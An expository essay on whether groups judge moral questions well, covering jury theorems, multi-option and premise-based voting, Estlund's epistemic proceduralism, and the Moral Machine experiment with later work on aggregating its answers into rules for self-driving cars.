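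In both experiments, the groups rated the rule-breaking as more acceptable than their members had when they first judged alone. In the first experiment, held face to face, the groups' ratings were significantly higher than the ratings individuals gave alone, both before and after the discussion. In the second, held online, the average rating rose from 3.87 to 4.11 in the groups and then fell to 4.01 when people judged alone again, though this fall was not statistically significant. People's private ratings before and after the discussion did not differ significantly in either experiment. Many participants seem to have accepted a group verdict without being persuaded by it.

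Keshmirian suggests that breaking a rule feels less stressful in company. In the online experiment, participants reported less anxiety after the group stage than after first judging alone. But they reported even less after judging alone a second time, when their ratings were no longer significantly higher than at the start, so lower stress can't be the whole explanation. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a computational model to separate possible causes and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but no less sensitive to moral rules. This also counts against the idea that groups mind breaking rules less.

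Neither explanation shows whether the groups judged better. Utilitarians may see the higher ratings as an improvement, since the rule-breaking benefits more people than it harms, but people who think it is wrong to kill an innocent person whatever the benefits will see them as a mistake. The ratings measure how acceptable people found a decision, and we can't score them for accuracy without settling this dispute. In the online experiment, the average rose from just below the midpoint of the scale, which the experimenters had labelled morally neutral, to just above it, and we can't tell whether that brought it closer to the truth.

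The same problem affects a much larger study. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) studied 1,096 complete groups of three from the audience of a live event in Buenos Aires and 194 from one in Vancouver. Participants rated controversial acts from 0 to 10 and stated how confident they were. In Buenos Aires, the acts were a late abortion, consensual sex between siblings, smothering a baby to save the rest of a family from soldiers, and deleting an artificial intelligence that asks to be spared. Each group then had two minutes to agree on a rating or record that it could not.

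Groups agreed more often when their members' initial ratings were close together. They also agreed more often when the person whose rating was in the middle was confident, and that person's initial rating had the most influence on the group's. Navajas and colleagues call these people "confident grays" and think they act as mediators. But discussion didn't reliably make people more moderate. The average rating in a group moved away from the middle of the scale in 41.1 percent of the debates and towards it in 42.5 percent.

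An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had almost the same design but asked factual questions. They could therefore compare the groups' answers with the correct ones, and found that averaging the conclusions of a few debates was more accurate than averaging the opinions of a large crowd. There are no known correct answers to compare the abortion ratings with. If late abortion is completely acceptable, a mediator who persuades a group to settle on 5 draws some members towards the correct answer and others away from it. Participants became more confident after talking, even in groups that failed to agree, but people can also become more confident in a wrong answer.

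Discussion also makes it harder to estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement. Suppose the three raters who agreed pairwise 68 percent of the time talk before judging, and then agree 82 percent of the time. A latent-truth model that excludes the mirror image will raise its estimate of their accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9, even if the only change is that two of them have started deferring to the third.

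## What happens when a moral question has more than two answers?

Many moral questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose people vote on when scientists may perform painful experiments on animals. Some will say never, some will say only to study serious diseases, and others will allow any scientific research or even the testing of cosmetics.

List and Goodin extend Condorcet's theorem to questions with more than two answers. They use plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. They assume that exactly one option is correct, that voters judge independently, and that each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. They prove that the correct option is then more likely than any other to win, and that its probability of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

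The correct option can be likely to win even when voters' competence is well below one half, because it needs more votes than each rival, not more than all of them combined. Suppose the correct answer is "only for serious diseases", and each voter chooses it with probability 0.4, "any research" with 0.3, "cosmetics too" with 0.2 and "never" with 0.1. List and Goodin calculate that the correct answer wins outright with probability 0.51 for 11 voters, 0.77 for 51 and 0.98 for 301. On average, it leads its closest rival by ten percentage points. Chance typically shifts this lead by about 12 points among 51 voters, but by only about 5 among 301.

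When voters are barely better than chance, a group's accuracy rises slowly with its size. If each voter has a 0.34 probability of choosing the correct option and a 0.33 probability of choosing each of two others, the correct option wins with probability 0.41 among 301 voters and 0.49 among 1,001. As Estlund points out, it is still more likely to fail than to win. A bell-curve approximation suggests that a group needs roughly 44,000 voters to be right 99 times in 100, which supports List and Goodin's remark that a city-sized electorate is enough even in such cases.

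With *k* options, a large electorate will almost certainly choose the correct one if each voter's competence, the probability of choosing correctly, is just above 1/*k* and voters spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. But prejudice and self-interest tend to push errors towards one option. If each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.4 but "any research" with probability 0.45, because people want the benefits of research, a large electorate will almost certainly choose "any research". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if a jury theorem makes huge groups infallible, that may be a reason to doubt its premises. This applies to List and Goodin's second proposition too.

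### Does the voting rule matter?

List and Goodin also compare plurality rule with four rules that use each voter's full ranking of the options. Pairwise comparison selects the option that beats every other option head to head. The Borda count gives each option points according to its place in each ranking. The Hare system repeatedly removes the option ranked first by the fewest voters, while the Coombs system repeatedly removes the option ranked last by the most voters.

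When each of 51 voters has a 0.51 probability of choosing the correct option and probabilities of 0.25 and 0.24 of choosing the two wrong ones, all five rules select the correct option at least 97 percent of the time. List and Goodin conclude that the choice of rule hardly affects accuracy once the electorate is at all large, so people can choose a rule for its fairness or simplicity. This understates the disadvantage of plurality rule in groups of 51. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, plurality rule selects the correct option 67 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the Borda count. The gap closes only in larger electorates, as the accuracy of every rule approaches 100 percent.

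The similarity also depends on List and Goodin's model of rankings, which they describe as merely illustrative. In it, a voter's second choice depends on how popular the remaining options are, not on how similar they are to the voter's first choice. But someone who would ban all experiments will probably rank "only for serious diseases" second. Suppose 40 percent of voters favor "any research", 33 percent "only for serious diseases" and 27 percent a ban, and that everyone who doesn't put "only for serious diseases" first puts it second. Plurality rule selects "any research" however large the electorate, even if "only for serious diseases" is the correct answer. The other four rules all select "only for serious diseases", which would beat "any research" by 60 to 40 and a ban by 73 to 27.

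Head-to-head votes can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. List shows in an appendix that slight departures from a perfectly even spread of rankings can make such cycles extremely rare in a large electorate. But if voters' rankings lean towards the circular pattern, a cycle becomes almost certain.

Voters may also abandon their favorite option to stop one they dislike. *On a Three-Alternative Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) examines strategic voters who all want the same outcome but have different information. With three options, plurality rule always has an equilibrium (a pattern of voting in which no single voter would gain by changing their vote) that uses this information efficiently. The result doesn't guarantee that voters will reach that equilibrium, and people who disagree about animal experiments may not want the same outcome.

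### Turning the question into yes or no

Suppose officials ask the voters from the four-option example to vote yes or no on allowing painful experiments only for serious diseases. If everyone who thinks another answer is correct votes no, each voter has a 0.4 probability of voting yes. A majority of 301 voters will approve the correct policy less than one time in a thousand. The same voters would choose it 98 percent of the time in the plurality vote.

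Estlund calls this difficulty the disjunction problem. A disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B", and here "no" means "any research, or cosmetics too, or never". Estlund imagines a choice between A, B and C in which voters are slightly better than chance, with a 0.34 probability of choosing the correct answer, A. That assumption may seem modest, but if someone combines B and C into one option, it would give voters a probability above 0.5 of choosing A, although they have learned nothing.

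Estlund observes that most political options could be divided further. A vote to build a bridge, for example, leaves open how many lanes it will have and when work will start. There is therefore no neutral way to count the options, and no neutral level of chance that we can presume voters exceed. Voters may still be competent, but anyone who relies on a jury theorem needs evidence of their competence on the question as it appears on the ballot.

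Goodin and Spiekermann can partly reply that voters need only find the best option on the agenda, not consider every possible bridge or every possible law on animal experiments. But this reply doesn't show how likely voters are to find that option. It is also hard to say which option is best when "no" could mean any of several policies, some better than the proposal and some worse.

The reply works better when the ballot states what will happen if the proposal fails. Suppose a "no" would keep a law allowing any research, so that voters compare two definite policies. In List and Goodin's model of rankings, each voter prefers the correct one with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, so a large electorate will almost always approve it. The voters' opinions have not changed, but supporters of a ban now have a reason to vote yes.

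Whoever sets the agenda can still determine the result. List and Goodin take the options as given, and quote the political scientist William Riker's view that no method of reducing many options to two is particularly fair. Under plurality rule, an organizer could also split the correct option into two versions, for example one with annual inspections of laboratories and one with biennial inspections. If each version gets 20 percent of the vote, "any research" wins with 30 percent.

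The agenda may also contain no morally acceptable option. If a legislature lets people choose only between "any research" and "cosmetics too", a competent electorate will reliably choose the better of the two. That decision is correct by Goodin and Spiekermann's standard, but it may still permit something wrong.

### When majorities contradict themselves

People often base a moral conclusion on several premises, and a group can contradict itself if it votes on all of them. Suppose a three-member ethics committee is considering an experiment, and its members agree that only the animal's pain could make it wrong. They vote as follows:

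| | The animal feels pain | If it does, the experiment is wrong | The experiment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member of a group can be consistent even when majority votes accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Legal theorists noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit calls it the discursive dilemma.

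In *Collective Wisdom*, List repeats an example from Jon Elster. In 1789, the French Constituent Assembly debated whether to have two legislative chambers instead of one. The Assembly was divided into three groups of roughly equal size. The reactionaries thought that two chambers would stabilize the regime, and they didn't want it to be stable. The moderates also thought that two chambers would stabilize the regime, but they wanted stability. The radicals wanted stability too, but thought that two chambers would destabilize the regime. So a majority wanted stability and a majority thought that two chambers would bring it, but a majority also opposed two chambers. The Assembly voted only on whether to have two chambers, and rejected the proposal.

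Changing the voting rule can't remove the problem without some sacrifice. List reports a theorem he proved with Franz Dietrich. It covers procedures that accept any consistent set of individual opinions, answer every question, and decide each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. If such a procedure always gives consistent answers on suitably connected propositions, it must always adopt one particular person's opinions or always reverse them.

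A group could instead accept a proposition, or its denial, only when more than two thirds of its members accept it. This rule would keep the ethics committee consistent but leave all three of its questions unanswered. Otherwise the group can treat premises and conclusions differently, either by voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion from the results, or by voting only on the conclusion.

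### Premises or conclusion?

Suppose both premises about the experiment are true, and each voter has a 0.6 probability of being right about each one, independently of the other. Only about 36 percent of voters (0.6 × 0.6) will accept both premises and reach the true conclusion, so a large group that votes on the conclusion will almost certainly reject it. If the group votes on each premise separately, about 60 percent will accept each one, though not necessarily the same people, and the group will almost certainly derive the true conclusion.

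*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) proves that if both premises are true and voters' competence on each is between 0.5 and the square root of one half (about 0.71), the probability of such a conflict tends to 1 as the group grows. Above that range, more than half of voters are right about both premises, so voting on the conclusion works too. The published version, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), suggests that the conflict is likely under plausible conditions.

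If at least one premise is false, voting on the conclusion has an advantage, because people can correctly reject the conclusion for the wrong reasons. For example, if the animal feels pain but the moral premise is false, someone who gets both premises wrong will still correctly judge that the experiment is not wrong. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2006) shows that voting on the premises is always better for reaching the truth for the right reasons, but that voting on the conclusion is sometimes better if only the answer matters. *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the paper, finds that this tends to happen when there are few voters, competence is low and the premises are unlikely to be true.

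The table assumes a competence of 0.6 on each premise. The last two columns also assume that each premise is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the other.

| Number of voters | Both premises true: vote on premises | Both premises true: vote on conclusion | All cases: vote on premises | All cases: vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
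| 101 | 0.96 | below 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

With three voters, voting on the conclusion is slightly more reliable overall, but a committee that approved every experiment without looking at it would also be right 75 percent of the time, because an experiment is wrong only when both premises are true, which happens a quarter of the time. The 101 people who vote on the conclusion do no better than that, since they almost always approve the experiment. If permitting a wrongful experiment is worse than forbidding a permissible one, voting on the conclusion is a poor way to decide, even for a small committee.

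These results assume that being right about one premise doesn't make a person more likely to be right about the other. List notes that the procedures give different answers less often if a voter's judgments on the two premises tend to be right or wrong together. If each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right about each premise, the correlation between being right about one and being right about the other must exceed about 0.58 before more than half of voters can be expected to get both right. Some correlation is plausible here, because someone who wants the experiment to go ahead has a motive to doubt both that the animal feels pain and that its pain matters.

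Voting on premises also fails if voters are worse than chance on one of them. If both premises are true and voters have competence 0.7 on the factual one but 0.45 on the moral one, the majority in a large group will reject the moral premise, and the group will wrongly approve the experiment. List describes a version of the procedure in which different people specialize in different premises. Biologists could then decide whether the animal feels pain, but this wouldn't improve anyone's judgment of the moral premise. List also observes that, on some accounts, a normative premise has no truth value of its own. In that case, only the vote about pain could be right or wrong.

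A vote on the premises is also easier to manipulate than a vote on the conclusion. If the French Assembly had voted honestly on the premises, it would have endorsed two chambers. The reactionaries could have prevented this by denying that two chambers would bring stability, and the radicals by denying that stability was desirable. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that a vote on the conclusion gives nobody a reason to misreport their view of the premises.

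The result of a vote can depend on how finely the group divides the premises. Suppose one member of a committee thinks an experiment is unnecessary because a computer model would answer the same question. Another thinks it is unnecessary because other scientists already know the answer, and a third rejects both reasons. If the committee votes on whether the experiment is unnecessary, the answer is yes by two votes to one. If it votes on each reason separately, it rejects both by two votes to one, so it has no reason left to call the experiment unnecessary.

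## Why does Estlund defend democracy without the jury theorem?

A group whose majorities contradict one another may still make good decisions. Estlund gives the example of a patient who consults a panel of doctors. If a majority vote is the most reliable way to choose each part of the treatment, the patient has little reason to care whether the panel's votes are consistent with one another. In *Democratic Authority*, he judges states in a similar way. He argues that citizens have a duty to obey democratic laws partly because democracies tend to decide well, but he doesn't think the jury theorem shows that they do.

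### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund has to assume that some political decisions are better than others, but he tries to assume very little about what makes them better. On his minimal notion of truth, if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Even people who think that moral statements express commitments rather than beliefs can accept this. Estlund means to exclude only what he calls political nihilism, the view that there are no standards for judging political decisions. A nihilist would have to regard civil-rights campaigners as confused, since they thought that some laws were better than others whatever the legislature decided. Estlund also supposes that some things are unjust regardless of what anyone thinks. This assumption goes beyond the minimal notion of truth, and a conventionalist would reject it.

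Estlund argues that fairness alone can't justify democracy, as many theorists would like it to, because a coin toss is also fair. A country could keep its candidates and referendum questions but decide between them by random draw instead of voting. Everyone would have equal influence, since nobody could change the result, and the country would save the cost of campaigns, but hardly anyone would accept this. Estlund suggests that we want the result to depend on people's views because we expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

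A proceduralist might answer that people are owed an equal say, and a coin toss gives them no say. Estlund responds that a procedure is purely fair only if its result would stay the same however the people involved changed. A coin toss passes this test, but majority rule fails it because its result depends on votes. Anyone who insists that the result depend on votes has added a standard for outcomes, such as matching what more people prefer, and can no longer object to Estlund for having one.

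The coin toss shows that we want more from a vote than equal treatment, but the other thing we want may be control rather than accuracy. People want to choose their own spouses without believing that they choose better than a matchmaker would, and they may want control over their laws for the same reason.

### Experts and bosses

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what ought to be done, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. The quality of decisions can therefore matter without justifying epistocracy, his term for rule by the people who judge best. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Similarly, even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may force atheists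 to live by Catholic doctrine.

Estlund argues that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. Many mistaken views are qualified, but some, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule, are not, so objections based on them don't count. An expert's claim to rule fails if a qualified person could doubt the expertise, and the demographic objection applies this test to extra votes for the educated. Equal voting needs less justification because it doesn't permanently place some citizens under others.

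Estlund gives no general account of which views are qualified, and decides particular cases when his argument depends on them. He also says that a person must accept the acceptability requirement itself to be qualified, because the requirement would fail its own test if people who reject it could be qualified. Committed epistocrats, who think that knowledge entitles people to rule, are therefore disqualified, and their objections to the requirement do not count. Estlund sees nothing inconsistent in this, but it makes his argument unlikely to persuade them.

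### Wrong but binding

Estlund calls his view epistemic proceduralism. He argues that a democratic law can bind citizens because of the procedure that produced it, even when the law is unjust, provided that the procedure tends to produce good decisions. His model is a criminal trial. If a jury wrongly convicts someone after a proper trial, the jailer still shouldn't release them, and if it wrongly acquits someone, nobody may punish them privately. Yet verdicts would have little authority if juries decided at random. Likewise, a citizen whose taxes under a democratic law are somewhat too high should normally pay them. This authority has limits, since no vote could make it right to boil criminals in oil.

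For Estlund, democracy must do better than a random choice, and there must be no clearly more accurate system that all qualified points of view could accept. He measures "better than random" in two ways. A law that justice requires should be more likely to pass than laws in general, and a law that passes should be more likely to be permissible than an average proposal.

Suppose a legislature considers 100 proposals, of which justice requires 20, permits another 50 and forbids 30. If it tossed a coin for each, it would pass about half of each kind, and 70 percent of its laws would be permissible. Suppose instead that it passes 12 of the required laws, 26 of the optional ones and 12 of the forbidden ones. It has then passed 60 percent of the required laws, and 76 percent of the laws it passed are permissible. It does better than the coin on both measures, though it has passed 12 unjust laws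 and failed to pass eight required ones.

Most citizens never agreed to obey such a legislature. Estlund answers that refusing consent has no effect if the refusal would be wrong. Suppose you owe a friend a great deal of help, and they ask you to clean a garage with them under their direction. If it would be wrong to refuse, Estlund thinks you are under the friend's authority in this matter whether you agree or not. He calls this normative consent, and argues that citizens would likewise be wrong to refuse the authority of a reasonably accurate democracy. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that normative consent cannot establish political authority. A duty to obey does seem easier to establish in the garage case than in the political one, because the helper owes a particular person for past favors.

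### The case against the theorem

Estlund says in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* there are "fatal" obstacles to using the jury theorem, and a chapter of *Democratic Authority* sets them out. Without these obstacles, the theorem would help his defense, because it suggests that large majorities are nearly infallible, and such majorities would easily meet his standard.

Estlund begins with the theorem's independence condition, which he doesn't consider the main difficulty. He thinks critics make too much of voters' influence on one another, since votes can remain statistically independent even if people partly follow an opinion leader. He also thinks some defenders are wrong to assume that votes are independent as long as people make up their own minds. He concludes that nobody yet knows enough to say that real electorates fail the condition. That was a generous view of the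 theorem, since even a small correlation across a whole electorate can remove most of the benefit of having many voters.

Estlund next considers the jury theorem's restriction to two options. He accepts that List and Goodin's extension to several options is real progress. It gives modest results for a thousand barely competent voters, though he reports that unpublished calculations by List and Spiekermann tend to support his guess that much larger electorates would do well. But a vote between two finalists may come after a process that has already eliminated the best option.

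Estlund's main objection to the jury theorem is that nobody is entitled to assume that individual voters are better than chance, because of systematic prejudice and the disjunction problem.

Estlund turns to an argument based on Bayes' rule, in which each person treats other people's votes as evidence. If every voter has competence 0.6 and votes independently, a lead of ten votes multiplies the odds in favor of the leading answer by 1.5^10, or about 58. But if competence is 0.4, the same lead divides the odds by about 58. Voters who update this way must already assume that the others are better than chance, so this argument has the same gap.

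Finally, Estlund argues that the theorem doesn't describe what people usually mean by the wisdom of a group. Aristotle compared a crowd's judgment to a feast to which many people contribute dishes that complement one another, which is better than a dinner that one person provides. The theorem applies equally well to a thousand weighted coins, which have no perspectives to combine. Estlund returns to the blind men and the elephant. If they revise their opinions after most of them have voted no, they will become surer of the wrong answer, but they could find the right one by telling one another what they felt.

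### Must the minority change its mind?

Even if the theorem's assumptions held, Estlund sees a problem, the deference problem, with basing the duty to obey on the majority's being right. Citizens who voted against a law think that the majority was wrong. To give them a reason to obey, the theory has to imply that they were probably mistaken. Rousseau accepted this consequence, writing that when the opposing opinion wins, "this proves merely that I was in error", in a passage that Estlund (1997) uses as an epigraph in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*. Estlund sides with John Rawls, who held that citizens normally submit their conduct to democratic authority but not their judgment.

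The demand for deference is severe if majorities are nearly infallible. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that euthanasia is wrong, and then a majority that is right 99.9 percent of the time approves it. If your reasons are independent of the other voters' errors, you should now be about 99 percent sure that the majority is right. But if majorities are right only 70 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of shared circumstances, you can still be 79 percent sure that euthanasia is wrong. The demand for deference therefore comes mostly from the classical theorem's claim that majorities are almost certain to be right, and weaker versions of the theorem largely avoid it.

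Estlund suspects that even a very high probability that a moral view is correct might not be a good reason to adopt it. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, and you know that exactly 999 of the statements are true. You draw one that reads "Physician-assisted suicide is sometimes morally permissible." He thinks you could admit that the statement is almost certainly true and still not share the judgment, although it would be irresponsible to treat a physicist's statement about simultaneity that way. He concedes that this is puzzling, and that it is probably not sensible to call something true while refusing to believe it. A simpler explanation is that the card gives you a reason to believe the statement but no understanding of why assisted suicide would be permissible, and people expect to understand their moral views more than they expect to understand physics.

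Estlund doesn't need to solve this puzzle to defend epistemic proceduralism. Dissenters may go on thinking that the law is wrong, and may even have better reasons than the majority. He argues only that they have a moral reason to obey the law, not that they have a reason to believe it is correct.

### Discussion and disasters

Estlund relies on public discussion instead of the theorem. He imagines a deliberation in which everyone affected takes part or has a spokesperson, nobody can threaten anyone else, time is unlimited, and people recognize good reasons when they hear them. He thinks such a group would tend to decide well whatever justice turns out to be, much as scientists can trust an experimental method before they know its results.

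Real politics shouldn't simply copy this model. If one side threatens violence and nobody can stop it, a counterthreat may do more than further calm argument to bring the result close to what a free discussion would have reached. But voters do have to think about justice as well as their own interests. Estlund notes that even the largest famines usually affect only a small part of a country's population, so selfish voters would have little reason to prevent them.

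Estlund proposes judging how well democracies decide by how well they avoid six disasters, which he calls primary bads: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He excludes justified wars and the collapse of systems that are even worse. Nearly everyone agrees that a government should avoid these disasters, so the test doesn't depend on a disputed theory of justice. He thinks that if democracies do far better than chance at avoiding them, this supports the view that they do better than chance overall, when decisions are weighted by importance.

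Suppose a country makes ten grave decisions worth 20 points each and 300 lesser ones worth one point each, all between two options. If it gets nine of the grave decisions right but only 45 percent of the others, it scores 315 points, while flipping a coin would score 250 on average. The country beats chance overall, although it does worse than chance on most questions. If each grave decision were worth only two points, the country would score 153, below the coin's average of 160. Estlund doesn't say what the weights should be.

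Estlund's standard is lower than near-infallibility, but it is still not easy to show that a democracy meets it. He admits that discussion can produce groupthink and polarization, and he leaves the evidence about how democracies handle the six disasters to others. Comparing democracy with chance is also difficult. If both parties in an election would prevent a famine, a coin toss between them would too, so the absence of famine doesn't show that the voters chose well.

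The extrapolation is especially doubtful for moral questions. Estlund chose the primary bads because people agree about them, but questions such as euthanasia and abortion are put to a vote because people disagree. A democracy can also avoid the primary bads and still decide a moral question badly. In 1964 California was in no danger of famine or political collapse, yet its voters chose to protect racial discrimination in housing. If a democracy does worse than chance on a certain kind of moral question, it is hard to see why its success in preventing epidemics should oblige anyone to obey its laws on that question.

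### Replies and objections

Goodin and Spiekermann warn against dismissing the theorem quickly. They reinterpret its independence and competence conditions so that jury theorems apply more widely, and use the results to compare political institutions. According to Democratic Audit's *Book Review* (2020), they argue that democracies tend to reach the right conclusions under practical conditions of competence, independence and sincerity. They also value discussion, partly because it can make individual voters more competent.

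The jury theorem gives its supporters an explanation of mass voting that Estlund lacks. He considers letting everyone join the discussion but having only a small, randomly chosen group vote, and finds nothing particularly offensive in the idea if it had practical advantages. A believer in the theorem would object that so small a group is much less accurate. If discussion raised everyone's competence to 0.55, eleven independent voters would reach the right decision 63 percent of the time, and 10,000 would do so almost always. But a national discussion gives all voters the same arguments and sometimes the same mistakes, so the real gain from having more voters could be much smaller.

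Estlund claims that democracy is the best of the generally acceptable ways to find the truth. In *On seeking the truth (whatever that is) through democracy*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus asks which truths the claim covers, how anyone could test it, and how democracy would find those truths. He grants that Estlund offers "suggestive considerations" for the claim. In a doctoral thesis at Durham University, Williams (not the author of the argument about moral catastrophes) objects that principles of legitimacy shouldn't depend on something that reasonable citizens will probably never be confident their governments achieve.

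Estlund's own acceptability requirement makes this objection more serious. If an unproven suspicion of bias is enough to rule out extra votes for the educated, a qualified person could also suspect that the whole electorate is worse than chance on, say, the treatment of prisoners. Estlund can reply that equal votes don't rank anyone, so they need less justification. But he also says that the claim that democracy is accurate must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He thinks only an extreme skeptic would deny that people have the basic abilities that good decisions require. That may be true, but someone who accepts this can still doubt that people use those abilities well on a question where most voters share a prejudice.

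Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, avoids the difficulty by giving up independent standards for outcomes. On this view, a decision is legitimate if the process behind it meets conditions of political and epistemic fairness, so nobody has to show that the process does better than a coin toss. Under theories of this kind, citizens are supposed to argue about which policy is better, even though no policy is better apart from the procedure. Estlund objects that this makes it hard to explain what they are arguing about.

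## What did the Moral Machine experiment measure?

Estlund relies on public discussion because he doubts that counting votes is enough to find the right answer. The Moral Machine experiment collected moral answers from about 2.3 million people without asking them to discuss anything. In June 2016, researchers at MIT opened a website that asks visitors how a self-driving car should act when its brakes have failed and it can't avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the almost 40 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories had made by December 2017.

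### Thirteen crashes

A visitor sees thirteen crashes in a session. Each has two possible outcomes, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves. In each outcome, one group of up to five characters dies and another survives. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. The twenty possible characters include a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

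The researchers studied nine attributes. Each session includes two crashes for each of six attributes: species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status. In a crash that tests age, for example, the characters on one side are younger counterparts of those on the other. The remaining crash is completely random. The software also varies the other three attributes, which are who dies if the car stays on course, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

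For each attribute, the researchers computed an average marginal component effect. This is the probability that users spare characters with one value of the attribute, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite value, averaged over all the other attributes. For age, the effect is 0.49. In decisions about age, one side is always younger and users spare exactly one side, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Users therefore spared the younger side in about 75 percent of these decisions and the older side in about 25 percent. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects, and the last column of the table converts them in the same way.

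| Users tended to favor | Effect | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

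The size of an effect depends partly on which crashes the software generates. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that five of the effects, including those for age and gender, would be about half as large if the analysis gave equal weight to crashes between similar groups, such as men against men.

An effect also doesn't show how many people share a preference. The effect of 0.12 for gender could mean that every user spares women 56 percent of the time, or that 12 percent of users always spare women and the other 88 percent ignore gender. A jury theorem concerns how many people vote each way, but the effect alone doesn't show whether most users thought gender should matter.

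### Who answered

The researchers also computed the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Grouping countries with similar results produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Users in the Eastern cluster favored the young much less strongly than others did. Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women over men. Most of these are differences of degree. In nearly all countries, for example, users spared women more often than men.

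The users chose to take part and don't represent the world's population. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Among the roughly 586,000 who gave details about themselves, 27 percent were women. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population in gender, age, income and education, the direction and order of the effects hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for the greater likelihood that people interested in driverless cars would visit the site. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

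The sample matters even more to a proceduralist. A fair vote gives everyone affected an equal chance to take part, but most people who will share the road with these cars never heard of the website. National samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 respondents, so a few countries heavily influence the worldwide averages.

### From answers to a rule for cars

Some of the same researchers used the data to build a system that makes the decision for the car (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*). They intend it for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and the law doesn't settle. They began with about 18 million choices by 1.3 million users, roughly 14 each.

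They describe each outcome by a list of numbers *x*, such as how many people of each kind survive, and each user by a list of weights *β* that says how much each of these features matters to that user. The value of an outcome to the user is the weighted sum *β*·*x* plus some random noise. The probability that the user prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then

Φ(*β*·(*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. For each user, a computer finds the weights that make that user's actual choices most probable. It then averages the weights of all users, and in a new dilemma the car selects the outcome with the highest value according to the average.

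Noothigattu and colleagues prove that when a single model of this kind represents everybody, common voting rules such as plurality rule and the Borda count all choose the outcome with the highest value in the model. In the animal experiments example, these rules disagreed because of how voters ranked the options. The summary model replaces such patterns with a bell curve, which removes the disagreement before any voting rule is applied.

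Averaging people's weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose a car can save either one child or two elderly people. Two users give an extra life a weight of 0.6 and youth a weight of 0.4, so both would save the elderly pair. A third gives an extra life 0.1 and youth 0.9, so would save the child. The majority favors the pair, but the average weights are about 0.43 for an extra life and 0.57 for youth, so a car that uses the averages saves the child. Averaging lets a few people with extreme weights override many with moderate ones. Condorcet's theorem is about majority votes, so it doesn't directly apply here.

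### What happens to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how the averaging rule treats a minority. They imagine a population of two groups, where everyone within a group has the same weights. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow of length 1, a wider angle between the arrows means the groups disagree more often, and at 90 degrees they disagree in half of all dilemmas.

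The arrow for the average lies between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. If the minority makes up a share *α* of the population and the angle between the groups is *φ*, the angle between the average and the majority is

*ψ* = arctan( *α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*) ),

and the minority gets its way in a share *ψ*/*φ* of the disputes. The table applies this to a minority of 30 percent.

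| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than 30 percent of the disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups grow further apart. If people voted on each dilemma separately, the minority would lose every dispute. This is a flaw if the vote is meant to be a fair compromise, because there is then a reason to give the minority 30 percent of the decisions. Someone who thinks the majority is more likely to be right has no such reason.

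So far, both groups have reported their weights honestly. If a 30 percent minority reports honestly and the groups' arrows are at 90 degrees, the majority can tilt its reported weights about 25 degrees further away from the minority's, so that the average matches the majority's true weights exactly. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports. There may be no pair of fixed reports where neither group would gain by changing its own, but whenever such a pair exists, the majority wins every dispute.

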